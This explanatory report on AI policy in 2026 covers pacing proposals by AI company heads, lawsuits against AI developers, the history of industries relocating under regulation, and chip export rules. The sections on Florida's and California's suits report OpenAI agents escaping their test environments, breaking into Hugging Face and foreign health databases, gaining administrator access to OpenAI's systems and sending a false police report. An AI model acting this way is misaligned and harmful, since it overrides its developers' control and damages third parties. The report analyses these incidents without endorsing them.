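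On 30 November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, resident evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he also suggested letting the government block training or releases. A government that blocked a model until its developer met certain conditions would impose something close to an AI pause on that developer. Unlike a pause, however, Amodei's law would let companies carry on until an official stopped them.

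Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day.

### How the limits would work

Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent outsider to assess it, and have a board committee oversee all three. These checks could catch a careless company, but none of them limits how capable a model may become.

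Amodei wants resident evaluators, outside specialists who would work inside each company with almost the same access as employees. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that they would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would report incidents and could watch a model's training as it happens, whereas an auditor might see only the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that companies will control the arrangement until they make firm, public commitments.

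**A wait of 60 to 90 days.** A company would have to wait this long before using a new model to develop the next one. If each model mainly builds its successor, the wait limits how many generations can follow in a year:

generations per year = 365 ÷ (days to build a model + days of waiting)

For a company that needs 180 days to build a model, a 90-day wait cuts the rate from about 2 generations a year to 1.4. If AI shortened the build time to ten days, the same wait would cut the rate from 36 generations a year to fewer than 4. The rule would therefore burden companies little at an ordinary pace but greatly slow runaway self-improvement. However, it would not limit how much better each generation could be, and engineers could presumably keep working with older models during the wait.

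**Agreed capability limits.** In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. As a common measure they suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

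perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and at one in five its perplexity would be 5. A lower perplexity is better, so a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity.

Companies can measure perplexity easily, provided they all use the same text. But perplexity may not track danger, since a developer can make a model much better at hacking by training it on hacking tasks, without improving how well it predicts ordinary text.

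Altman and Brockman did not propose an inspector, a penalty or a number for the first limit, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because they did suggest setting the first threshold by whether people can still monitor what models do. But no company could break the rule as it stands, because nobody has set that threshold.

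### Refusals and doubts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a pause a few days before Amodei's September essay. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had already argued in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones and might steal American methods. This is a fair reply while Chinese companies are behind, but it would no longer apply once they caught up.

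David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, had said in September that the companies were "accepting responsibility". He dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. His reason was that safety rules impose fixed costs:

burden = yearly cost of compliance ÷ yearly revenue

If evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, and one with $50 million would spend 40%. Legislators could spare small companies much of this cost by exempting small models, but safety advocates worry about those models too, since anyone can download and alter some of them.

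Amodei's other requests fit the capture theory less well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for preemption and immunity, as tobacco companies and gun makers did.

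Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei wants the government to give the leading companies an exemption. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Resident evaluators and a public regulator would reduce that danger, but an exemption without them would allow something very like a cartel.

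Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Three weeks later, OpenAI signed an accord that included outside audits. It may have objected to the details of the state bills, but a company can also stop an audit that is voluntary.

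The companies usually reply that none of them can slow down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the signatories mention "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country. Each company would rather they all slow down than all race, but if the others race, it does better by racing too. Only a rule that binds them all would change that choice.

The companies' own conduct suggests this is only partly true. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after another agent escaped, at what Altman and Brockman called "a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. So a company can slow down alone for weeks, though perhaps not for years. Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to pull rivals towards safer habits, because it pulls them towards superintelligence as well.

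### The comparison with DuPont

DuPont also opposed limits before asking for them, and its support helped produce a treaty. The table compares its position with that of the AI companies.

| | DuPont, 1986–1988 | Leading AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the restricted product | 2% | Nearly all, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Replacement to sell | New chemicals at five to ten times the price | Existing models, or new ones that pass safety tests |
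| Main foreign rivals | European producers, whom a treaty would bind | Chinese developers, whom no agreement binds |
| Government at home | Regulators prepared to act | An administration opposed to general rules |
| What the company supported | Halving production, then ending it | Slower progress |

DuPont acted partly because it feared strict American rules, whereas AI companies had little reason to expect any under Trump. The administration did intervene unpredictably that summer, when it restricted several models and Anthropic had to suspend two of them for weeks. The companies may have preferred published rules to decisions made model by model. But the threat of such decisions was much weaker than the one DuPont faced, which makes it somewhat more likely that the AI companies' stated fears are sincere.

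An AI company could stay in business during a pause by selling its existing models, since it would not have to pay to train new ones, but those sales might not satisfy its investors. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A company valued at 25 times its yearly profit would have to earn $80 billion a year to be worth $2 trillion, so investors are evidently counting on models that do not exist yet.

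Existing AI could substitute for more capable AI in some jobs but not others. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters or answer customers may hardly notice a pause. Systems built for one task, such as predicting protein shapes, could provide part of the scientific benefit that Amodei hopes for. Neither kind of AI would satisfy a customer who wants a system that can take over any job a person does, because the value of such a system comes from its generality, which also makes it hard to control.

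Even where existing or narrow AI is good enough, the leading companies might not profit from it, because competitors could enter more easily than in DuPont's market for CFC substitutes. If nobody could release a stronger model, rivals would catch up with today's best models, and prices would probably fall. Small firms can also build many narrow systems.

The companies would rather sell a stronger model that has passed its tests, which is why they ask for pacing and not a pause. Such a model would resemble DuPont's HCFCs, which were less harmful than CFCs but still opposed by environmental groups. But the tests do not yet show that a much stronger model is safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring (making AI pursue the intended goals, and checking that it does) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.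 A binding limit could push companies to develop safer methods, as the ozone treaty pushed them to develop CFC substitutes, though the goal for AI is much less clearly defined.

The design of a common rule would determine who gains from it. A waiting period for every company favors the leader because it roughly preserves their order, while a fixed capability limit lets followers catch up. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead, which is truer of a waiting period than of a capability limit. Either rule would help companies outside the agreement and would probably hurt Nvidia, which sells chips to all the competitors.

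### What is left for a movement

In most of the earlier cases, campaigners had to overcome an industry's opposition before a government would act. In the case of AI, several company heads have asked for a law, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws. Pressing those companies further to admit the danger would therefore achieve little. It would be more useful to press legislators, and campaigners can now quote the industry to them.

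Campaigners can also press the companies to act on their stated support. They could ask OpenAI to back a particular state audit bill, or ask Anthropic to spend money against federal preemption, and publish the answers, much as Ralph Nader published votes in Congress. A company that praises regulation in general but fights each bill would then have to explain why.

A larger risk is that pacing replaces a pause. Leicht (2026) considers a pause a blunder and prefers pacing, but admits in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. Legislators could pass a mild version of pacing and consider the matter closed, much as dust limits ended France's first asbestos campaign. Campaigners who want a pause would need to say which tests or speed limits they would accept as a step towards it and which they would regard as a replacement.

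In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) thinks slogans will not slow AI and proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and national governments. Such an assembly would answer Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules, but it would still need governments to enforce its decisions.

Outside protest seems to have contributed little to the companies' change of position. Amodei attributes his own change to faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in, and writes that a pause "made little sense" when campaigners first proposed one in 2023. Company heads have reasons not to credit protesters, but the timing supports his account. London's largest march before the July statement drew about 300 people, and Altman was discussing a slower pace with White House officials in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. A range of 0–10 percentage points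 on Harrison's scale seems defensible for protest's contribution.

People inside the companies mattered more. Harrison defines protest broadly enough to include *Pacing the Frontier* and Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic. Coxon had signed the July statement and left six weeks later. Huamani and Chan note that the industry's September consensus came after Coxon left, although Pachocki had published his warning two days before the resignation. Companies compete hard for researchers, and Amodei says rivals become more interested in a safety practice once a few recruits have turned them down for lacking it. Campaigners may therefore have more influence by persuading researchers than by marching past their offices. VandeHei and Allen report that by late November some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop training new models altogether.

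## Lawsuits against AI developers, 2024–2026

While company heads asked Washington for a new law, families, states and nonprofits sued AI developers under existing laws. Families want compensation for deaths and injuries they blame on chatbot conversations. States want penalties and safer conduct, and California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Four nonprofits went furthest, asking a judge to stop five companies from building AI more capable than what they already had.

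### Families sue over chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed its technology. She argued that the app was a defective product, designed to keep children talking, and that its makers had failed to warn parents.

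The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to treat the words as speech at that stage, and she accepted that the app could count as a product for Garcia's claims about its design. The case never reached a jury because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

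The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their son to suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help. More families sued OpenAI that November.

Both companies changed their products while these cases were under way. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by OpenAI's steps, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). But OpenAI also faced pressure from state officials. Bonta was reviewing its plan to restructure, and he and Delaware's attorney general had written to the company about children's safety, as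 The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* reported.

Suicide, like lung cancer, has many causes, but these families have one advantage over the smokers who sued tobacco companies because a chatbot's logs record its exact replies to the user. Their lawsuits can make chatbots safer for teenagers, but none of the changes so far limits how capable the next model may be.

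### States ask for more than compensation

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, with an 83-page complaint that also named Sam Altman, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The case was originally about ChatGPT's dangers to children and other users. In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Florida also asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

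| Plaintiff | Date | Defendants | Limit on AI development requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Sued in June 2026, asked for the limit in September | OpenAI, Sam Altman | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight other states | October 2026 | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values |
| Four nonprofits | 12 November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI companies | No models more capable than the best on that date |
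| California | 16 November 2026 | OpenAI | Safer development and testing |

Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida made the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models. Florida can claim only part of the credit for the pause. OpenAI had already promised in August to slow development while it overhauled its systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and another agent escaped in September.

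The eight states' suits, which allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others, have a different weakness. Judges generally fit an order to the injury in the case, and a ban on self-improving models would do little to protect a teenager talking to an existing chatbot.

### California's case over the Hugging Face break-in

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing the models, missed signs in earlier weeks that agents were escaping, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the state, OpenAI and others have since discovered similar attacks by its agents, including some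 on foreign government health databases, and agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

California makes two main legal claims. It accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safety measures, and it calls the company's unsafe testing a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state also wants civil penalties, which under California's unfair competition law work like this:

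maximum penalty = number of violations × $2,500

If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. If the judge instead counted a misleading statement once for each of 10 million Californian users, the maximum would be $25 billion.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found. He pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards the company had produced since July. OpenAI could also argue that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. KQED reports that the company had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. That argument may fail, because a California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

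Local governments in California have already won a large public nuisance case over a dangerous product. They sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards removing the hazard from homes. But the case took 19 years, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend public nuisance law to the sale of opioid painkillers.

The case may produce useful information well before any verdict. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Discovery would let California demand internal documents under a judge's supervision, although OpenAI could ask the judge to keep them secret. A strict order on testing could also slow development, because developers train agents by letting them attempt tasks in the same kind of closed environment that failed in July. But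 OpenAI could carry on once it secured those environments.

### The nonprofits' complaint

The four nonprofits are Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971; the child-safety group Heat Initiative; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, which shares its name with the campaign behind October's walkout. In September the Alliance wanted something milder than the Sanders bill, but seven weeks later it asked a court for a freeze.

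They sued under California's unfair competition law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" lets plaintiffs borrow from other laws, so a company that breaks a computer-crime law in the course of business may also break this one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post, lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

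- recursive self-improvement;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Hacking is the easiest of these practices to call unlawful because statutes already forbid it. No American statute forbids building superintelligence, so the nonprofits need to persuade a judge that the work is unfair or a public nuisance. Their legal case is therefore weakest against the practices that a pause would have to stop.

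The nonprofits want a court order that would come close to an AI pause. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the order would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their most advanced ones as of 12 November 2026. It would also bar AI systems from independently carrying out or directing research into more capable AI. The judge would need a way to compare different models' capabilities, and developers outside the suit could continue building more capable systems.

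Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a filing by nonprofits, quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and a Google DeepMind paper. Because AI executives made such admissions in public, the plaintiffs did not have to spend years getting them from company files, as asbestos and tobacco plaintiffs did.

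The statements help prove that the companies foresaw a danger. They are weaker evidence that any particular model will cause a disaster, because Amodei's 25% estimate covers the whole future of AI and has no date. A drawback of using them in court is that company lawyers will presumably advise executives to stop giving public warnings, much as Sumner Simpson preferred to say less about asbestos.

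Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads the legal team. He has experience suing on the public's behalf, but as a private lawyer he no longer has the powers of the office. Private lawyers also worked on the states' tobacco cases, but state attorneys general hired them. An attorney general can sue under California's unfair competition law without having lost anything and can ask for penalties, while Platkin's clients have to show a loss of their own and can't collect penalties.

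Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. The companies also face a suit in which plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI down.

### Suing before the harm

The nonprofits want to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, and they first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Clarence Borel already had asbestosis when he sued, and the states that sued tobacco companies had already paid smokers' medical bills.

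Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to use California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), and that could well be enough to let them sue. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy. But the spending has to serve a mission the group already had, and it can't be preparation for the lawsuit. Public Citizen should find this easier to show than Irreplaceable, which launched its campaign only in August 2026. Federal courts are stricter, as the unions and firefighters who challenged the asbestos rule found a week after the nonprofits sued.

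It is harder to prove that the harm is close enough to justify an order. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might destroy the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 an appeals court held that a speculative fear gave no right to sue. The AI companies will probably argue that the fears about AI are speculative too. The nonprofits can answer that the collider's own physicists called it safe, while the heads of these companies do not say that about AI.

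They can also point to past harm, alleging that agents gained access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university library in New Mexico and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. The Iowa Attorney General's Office also joined a coalition of states in asserting that OpenAI's failures posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm". This evidence supports an order against hacking and escapes much better than it supports a halt to all stronger models. The incidents that open the complaint also involve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so they do little to justify restraining Meta or SpaceX.

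If the nonprofits ask for a temporary order before trial, California judges will weigh the nonprofits' chance of winning against the harm that waiting would do. A strong case on one can make up for a weaker case on the other, similar to the sliding scale in the *Ethyl* ruling on leaded petrol. But judges can't grant the order if the claim has no real chance of succeeding, however great the potential harm.

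Judges are also reluctant to close a business. In 1970 New York's highest court found that a cement plant was a nuisance to its neighbours but let it stay open if it paid them, because closing it would have cost far more than the damage. AI developers could argue that a freeze would cost far more than any harm so far, and that such a decision belongs to legislators. California judges may decline an unfair competition case that would require them to make complex economic policy or do a regulator's job.

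The nonprofits have a good reply about money, because nobody can compensate people killed in a catastrophe. They also quote a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover such an event. On the second point, they can argue that no American regulator is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to build, so a judge would not be taking over anyone's work.

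In 1984, before any harm had occurred, a federal judge blocked the University of California from releasing genetically modified bacteria outdoors. An appeals court agreed because officials had not properly studied the risks. The researchers ran their test in 1987. The judge could rely on a law requiring an environmental review, but no equivalent law applies to AI developers.

Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the freeze is much harder to win. He notes that people also use aircraft and medicines they can't completely predict. He seems right about the law as it stands. A judge who wanted to act could more easily put conditions on development than halt it, such as the outside oversight Florida has asked for or the secure testing California has asked for.

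### Insurance and liability bills

Insurers began excluding AI from coverage much earlier in its history than they did asbestos. In late 2025, W. R. Berkley, Great American and other American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from some policies. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available to insurers across the United States in January 2026. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, which may become more cautious or ask developers to cover their losses.

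A developer without enough insurance has to pay from its own assets, but it cannot lose more than it has:

expected cost to the company = chance of catastrophe × the smaller of (damage, assets plus insurance)

If a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. A company with $1 trillion in assets and no insurance would expect to pay only $10 billion of that, and the other $90 billion would fall on everyone else. Liability alone is therefore a poor deterrent against the largest disasters, even if the courts work perfectly.

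Federal legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some suits over errors by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about the models. Like the Sanders bill, both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. California already lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break the state's safety rules.

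The European Union dropped a planned law on AI liability in 2025. But its revised rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and do not require injured people to prove that the maker was careless.

Congress could also end many of the American cases, as it did with suits against gun makers in 2005. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a plan to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). If Congress cancelled only AI-specific rules, California and the nonprofits could still rely on general laws against nuisance and unfair business practices, but broad immunity would stop them. Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, won control of Congress in November 2026, which makes immunity less likely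 in the next two years.

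## Where restricted industries moved, and whether AI development could

Even if a California judge halted work at five AI companies, developers in other countries could carry on. Any national limit has this weakness. Companies may move their factories to a country with weaker rules, keep them at home and sell the product abroad, or lose customers to foreign rivals. A government can forbid its own companies to export machines or goods, but it usually needs other governments' help to restrain foreign rivals.

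### Asbestos machines, lead additive and cigarettes

In 1971, just before a Japanese law on workplace safety took effect, Japanese asbestos textile firms moved their machinery to South Korea under the guise of foreign investment. German firms followed, according to *The Asbestos Ban in Korea from a Grassroots Perspective* (Yoon, Kwak and colleagues, 2018). South Korea had no asbestos rules until 1981. By the early 1990s, its own asbestos textile plants were moving to Indonesia and China.

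A team from Japan, South Korea and Indonesia visited one of the Indonesian factories in August 2008 and found the Korean machines still running. *Monitoring and Simulating Environmental Asbestos Dispersion from a Textile Factory* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the workers breathed an average of 6.1 asbestos fibres per cubic centimetre of air, three times Indonesia's legal limit at the time. They had only cotton masks, which did not stop the dust. The team took one reading for each stage of production, so the figures are rough, but they are slightly higher than those from the Korean factory in the 1980s. Conditions at the Korean factory improved in the 1990s, after the machines left.

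Regulation explains the first move better than the second. Minami's *Exportation of hazardous material from developed country to developing country, case study* (2012) links the Japanese firms' departure to stricter rules around 1970. Yoon and colleagues say the Korean plants closed because they had become less competitive. The Indonesian factory used only 184 tons of asbestos a year, about 0.2% of the country's consumption, so the transfer of old machines explains very little of Indonesia's exposure to asbestos.

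Octel, a British company later renamed Innospec, had no need to move its factory because it made tetraethyl lead in England and sold it to countries that still allowed leaded petrol. The additive accounted for about 79% of the company's sales in 1998, according to Innospec's filing, so every country that switched to unleaded petrol threatened the business.

Innospec pleaded guilty to bribery in the United States and Britain in March 2010. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Innospec Inc. Pleads Guilty to FCPA Charges and Defrauding the United Nations*, it admitted paying about $2.9 million to Indonesian officials, and paying or promising at least $5.5 million in kickbacks and bribes for sales to Iraq. In 2006 it also paid Iraqi officials $150,000 to keep a competing product out of the country's refineries. The company was helping to delay the switch to a substitute as well as selling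 to customers who had not yet switched.

The corrupt contracts earned Innospec about $60 million in profit, according to Stanford's account. The settlement with American and British authorities cost it $40.2 million, although that also covered illegal sales to Cuba. British courts sent three former employees to prison, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*. Innospec did not stop making the additive for cars until 2020 (the LEAD Group's *TEL-related extracts from Innospec Quarterly Report*).

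The American government helped cigarette makers sell abroad. In the 1980s, while smoking was falling in the United States, American trade officials threatened Japan, Taiwan and South Korea with sanctions unless they opened their cigarette markets. All three opened them between 1986 and 1988. Thailand refused, and in 1990 a world trade panel ruled that it could not shut out foreign cigarettes while selling its own. The panel allowed Thailand to tax cigarettes and ban advertising, provided it treated all brands alike. The economists Frank Chaloupka and Adit Laixuthai later estimated that people in the four countries smoked nearly 10% more per head in 1991 than they would have if the markets had stayed closed.

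Clear cases of rivals taking over are harder to find. American CFC producers lost market share to European ones after the 1978 spray ban, but partly because they had lost customers at home. Canada was the third-largest asbestos producer in 1997, according to *A Worn-Out Welcome*, and by 2013 Russia, China, Brazil and Kazakhstan produced almost all of the world's asbestos. But Canada's mines had closed before the country banned asbestos, and world production fell from 4.8 million tons in 1980 to about 1.3 million in 2016, so the remaining producers had a bigger share of a much smaller market.

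### Old batteries and Mexican newborns

The best evidence that a rule in one country can harm people in another comes from battery recycling. In January 2009 the United States cut the lead it allowed in outdoor air from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.15. Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. Most of the American plants that exceeded the new limit recycled car batteries, which release lead when workers break and melt them.

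*North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) followed the effects on both sides of the border. Lead in the air near the affected American plants fell by 44% compared with areas that already met the limit. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were flat from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants (roughly, sales minus the cost of materials) grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, while similar Mexican industries shrank slightly.

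To measure the effect on health, the researchers compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican plant with those whose mothers lived two to four miles away. Lead is heavy and mostly settles near its source, so the babies farther away show what would probably have happened to the nearer ones without the extra pollution. The researchers used the same difference-in-differences method as the infant formula study, and compared mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year.

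| Mothers near a plant | Babies under 2.5 kg before 2009 | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 9.5% | 2.0 percentage points |
| Health ministry hospitals, which serve poorer families | 12.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

The researchers found no clear effect in private hospitals or other public ones. Their explanation fits less well with the timing of the increase, which appeared in 2009 and did not grow afterwards, even though exports kept rising for another five years. They suggest that public pressure on the plants may have reduced the harm in later years, but this is hard to check because nobody regularly measured lead in the air nearby.

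Most of the industry met the stricter limit and stayed in the country. According to the study, American output of recycled lead fell by 13% between 2007 and 2014, and 10 of the 15 plants remained open.

### Why most factories stay

Battery recycling seems to be an exception. The World Bank concluded in 2020 that strict environmental rules had not led industries to relocate on a large scale to countries with weaker rules. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) agree, in an appendix to the published version of their study, that the few careful studies of relocation from rich to poor countries have found little of it.

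*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) offers two reasons: controlling pollution is a small part of most industries' costs, and the industries that spend most on it are the hardest to move. The paper does report a significant effect in separate analyses of polluting industries that could move easily and of imports from developing countries. *Frontier of the Research on the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Teshima, 2023) points out that a chemical works is expensive to rebuild, whereas a battery recycler needs little more than used batteries and unskilled workers. It adds that neither country's statistics list battery recycling as a separate industry, so a study using ordinary industry data would have missed the move. Such studies may have missed other moves too.

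A company gains from moving when:

yearly saving from weaker rules × years > cost of moving + extra cost of supplying customers

Suppose a smelter would cost $50 million to move, ignoring the cost of supplying customers. It would take 25 years to recover that money by avoiding a rule that adds $2 million a year to its costs, but only 15 months by avoiding a ban that ends a profit of $40 million a year. The reviews mostly cover rules that add costs, so they are a poor guide to an AI pause, which would stop developers from building the products they expect to earn most from.

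Trade sometimes spreads a restriction instead of weakening it. In the years around the American asbestos ban of 1989, Korean carmakers had to fit asbestos-free brakes to the cars they exported. Yoon and colleagues think the ban mattered to America's trading partners even though it did not survive in court. A country that paused AI could similarly bar its businesses from buying access to stronger models from abroad. Developers would then gain less by moving, but the models they built abroad would be just as dangerous.

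### What an AI developer could take abroad

| What developers need | How easily it could leave |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Within weeks, if another country gives them visas |
| Existing models | Within an hour, over a fast connection |
| Rented computing | As soon as a foreign data centre has room |
| New data centres and their power supply | Usually years |
| Advanced chips | Only if the few suppliers, and their governments, allow it |

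A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and they are easy to copy:

file size = number of weights × bytes per weight

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A connection of ten gigabits a second could send it abroad in about 37 minutes. Many Chinese developers publish their weights. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) examines whether such models could win China influence abroad.

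A foreign company with copied weights can use an existing model, but training a much stronger one takes many advanced chips, and a few companies dominate their production. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A government that wanted to stop AI development from relocating would have a much better chance of controlling chips than people or files.

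### Chinese companies rent chips overseas

Recent American policy towards China has tested this idea. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese companies got around the limits by renting the same chips in other countries. The Chinese business magazine Caijing (2026) reports that companies commonly train their models in overseas data centres and then run them in China, since weaker chips are enough for running them. Renting was mostly legal, because the rules covered shipping chips but not using them over the internet.

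In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training on Nvidia chips in Thailand to evade the American controls. In the Malaysian state of Johor, data centres' contracted capacity grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, though not all of it served Chinese companies. So even large data centres can appear in a new place within about three years if the chips are available.

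The American government moved to close the gap on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the agency that controls exports, said the new rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the main provisions:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo.
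- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. The limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between sites.
- Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies.
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

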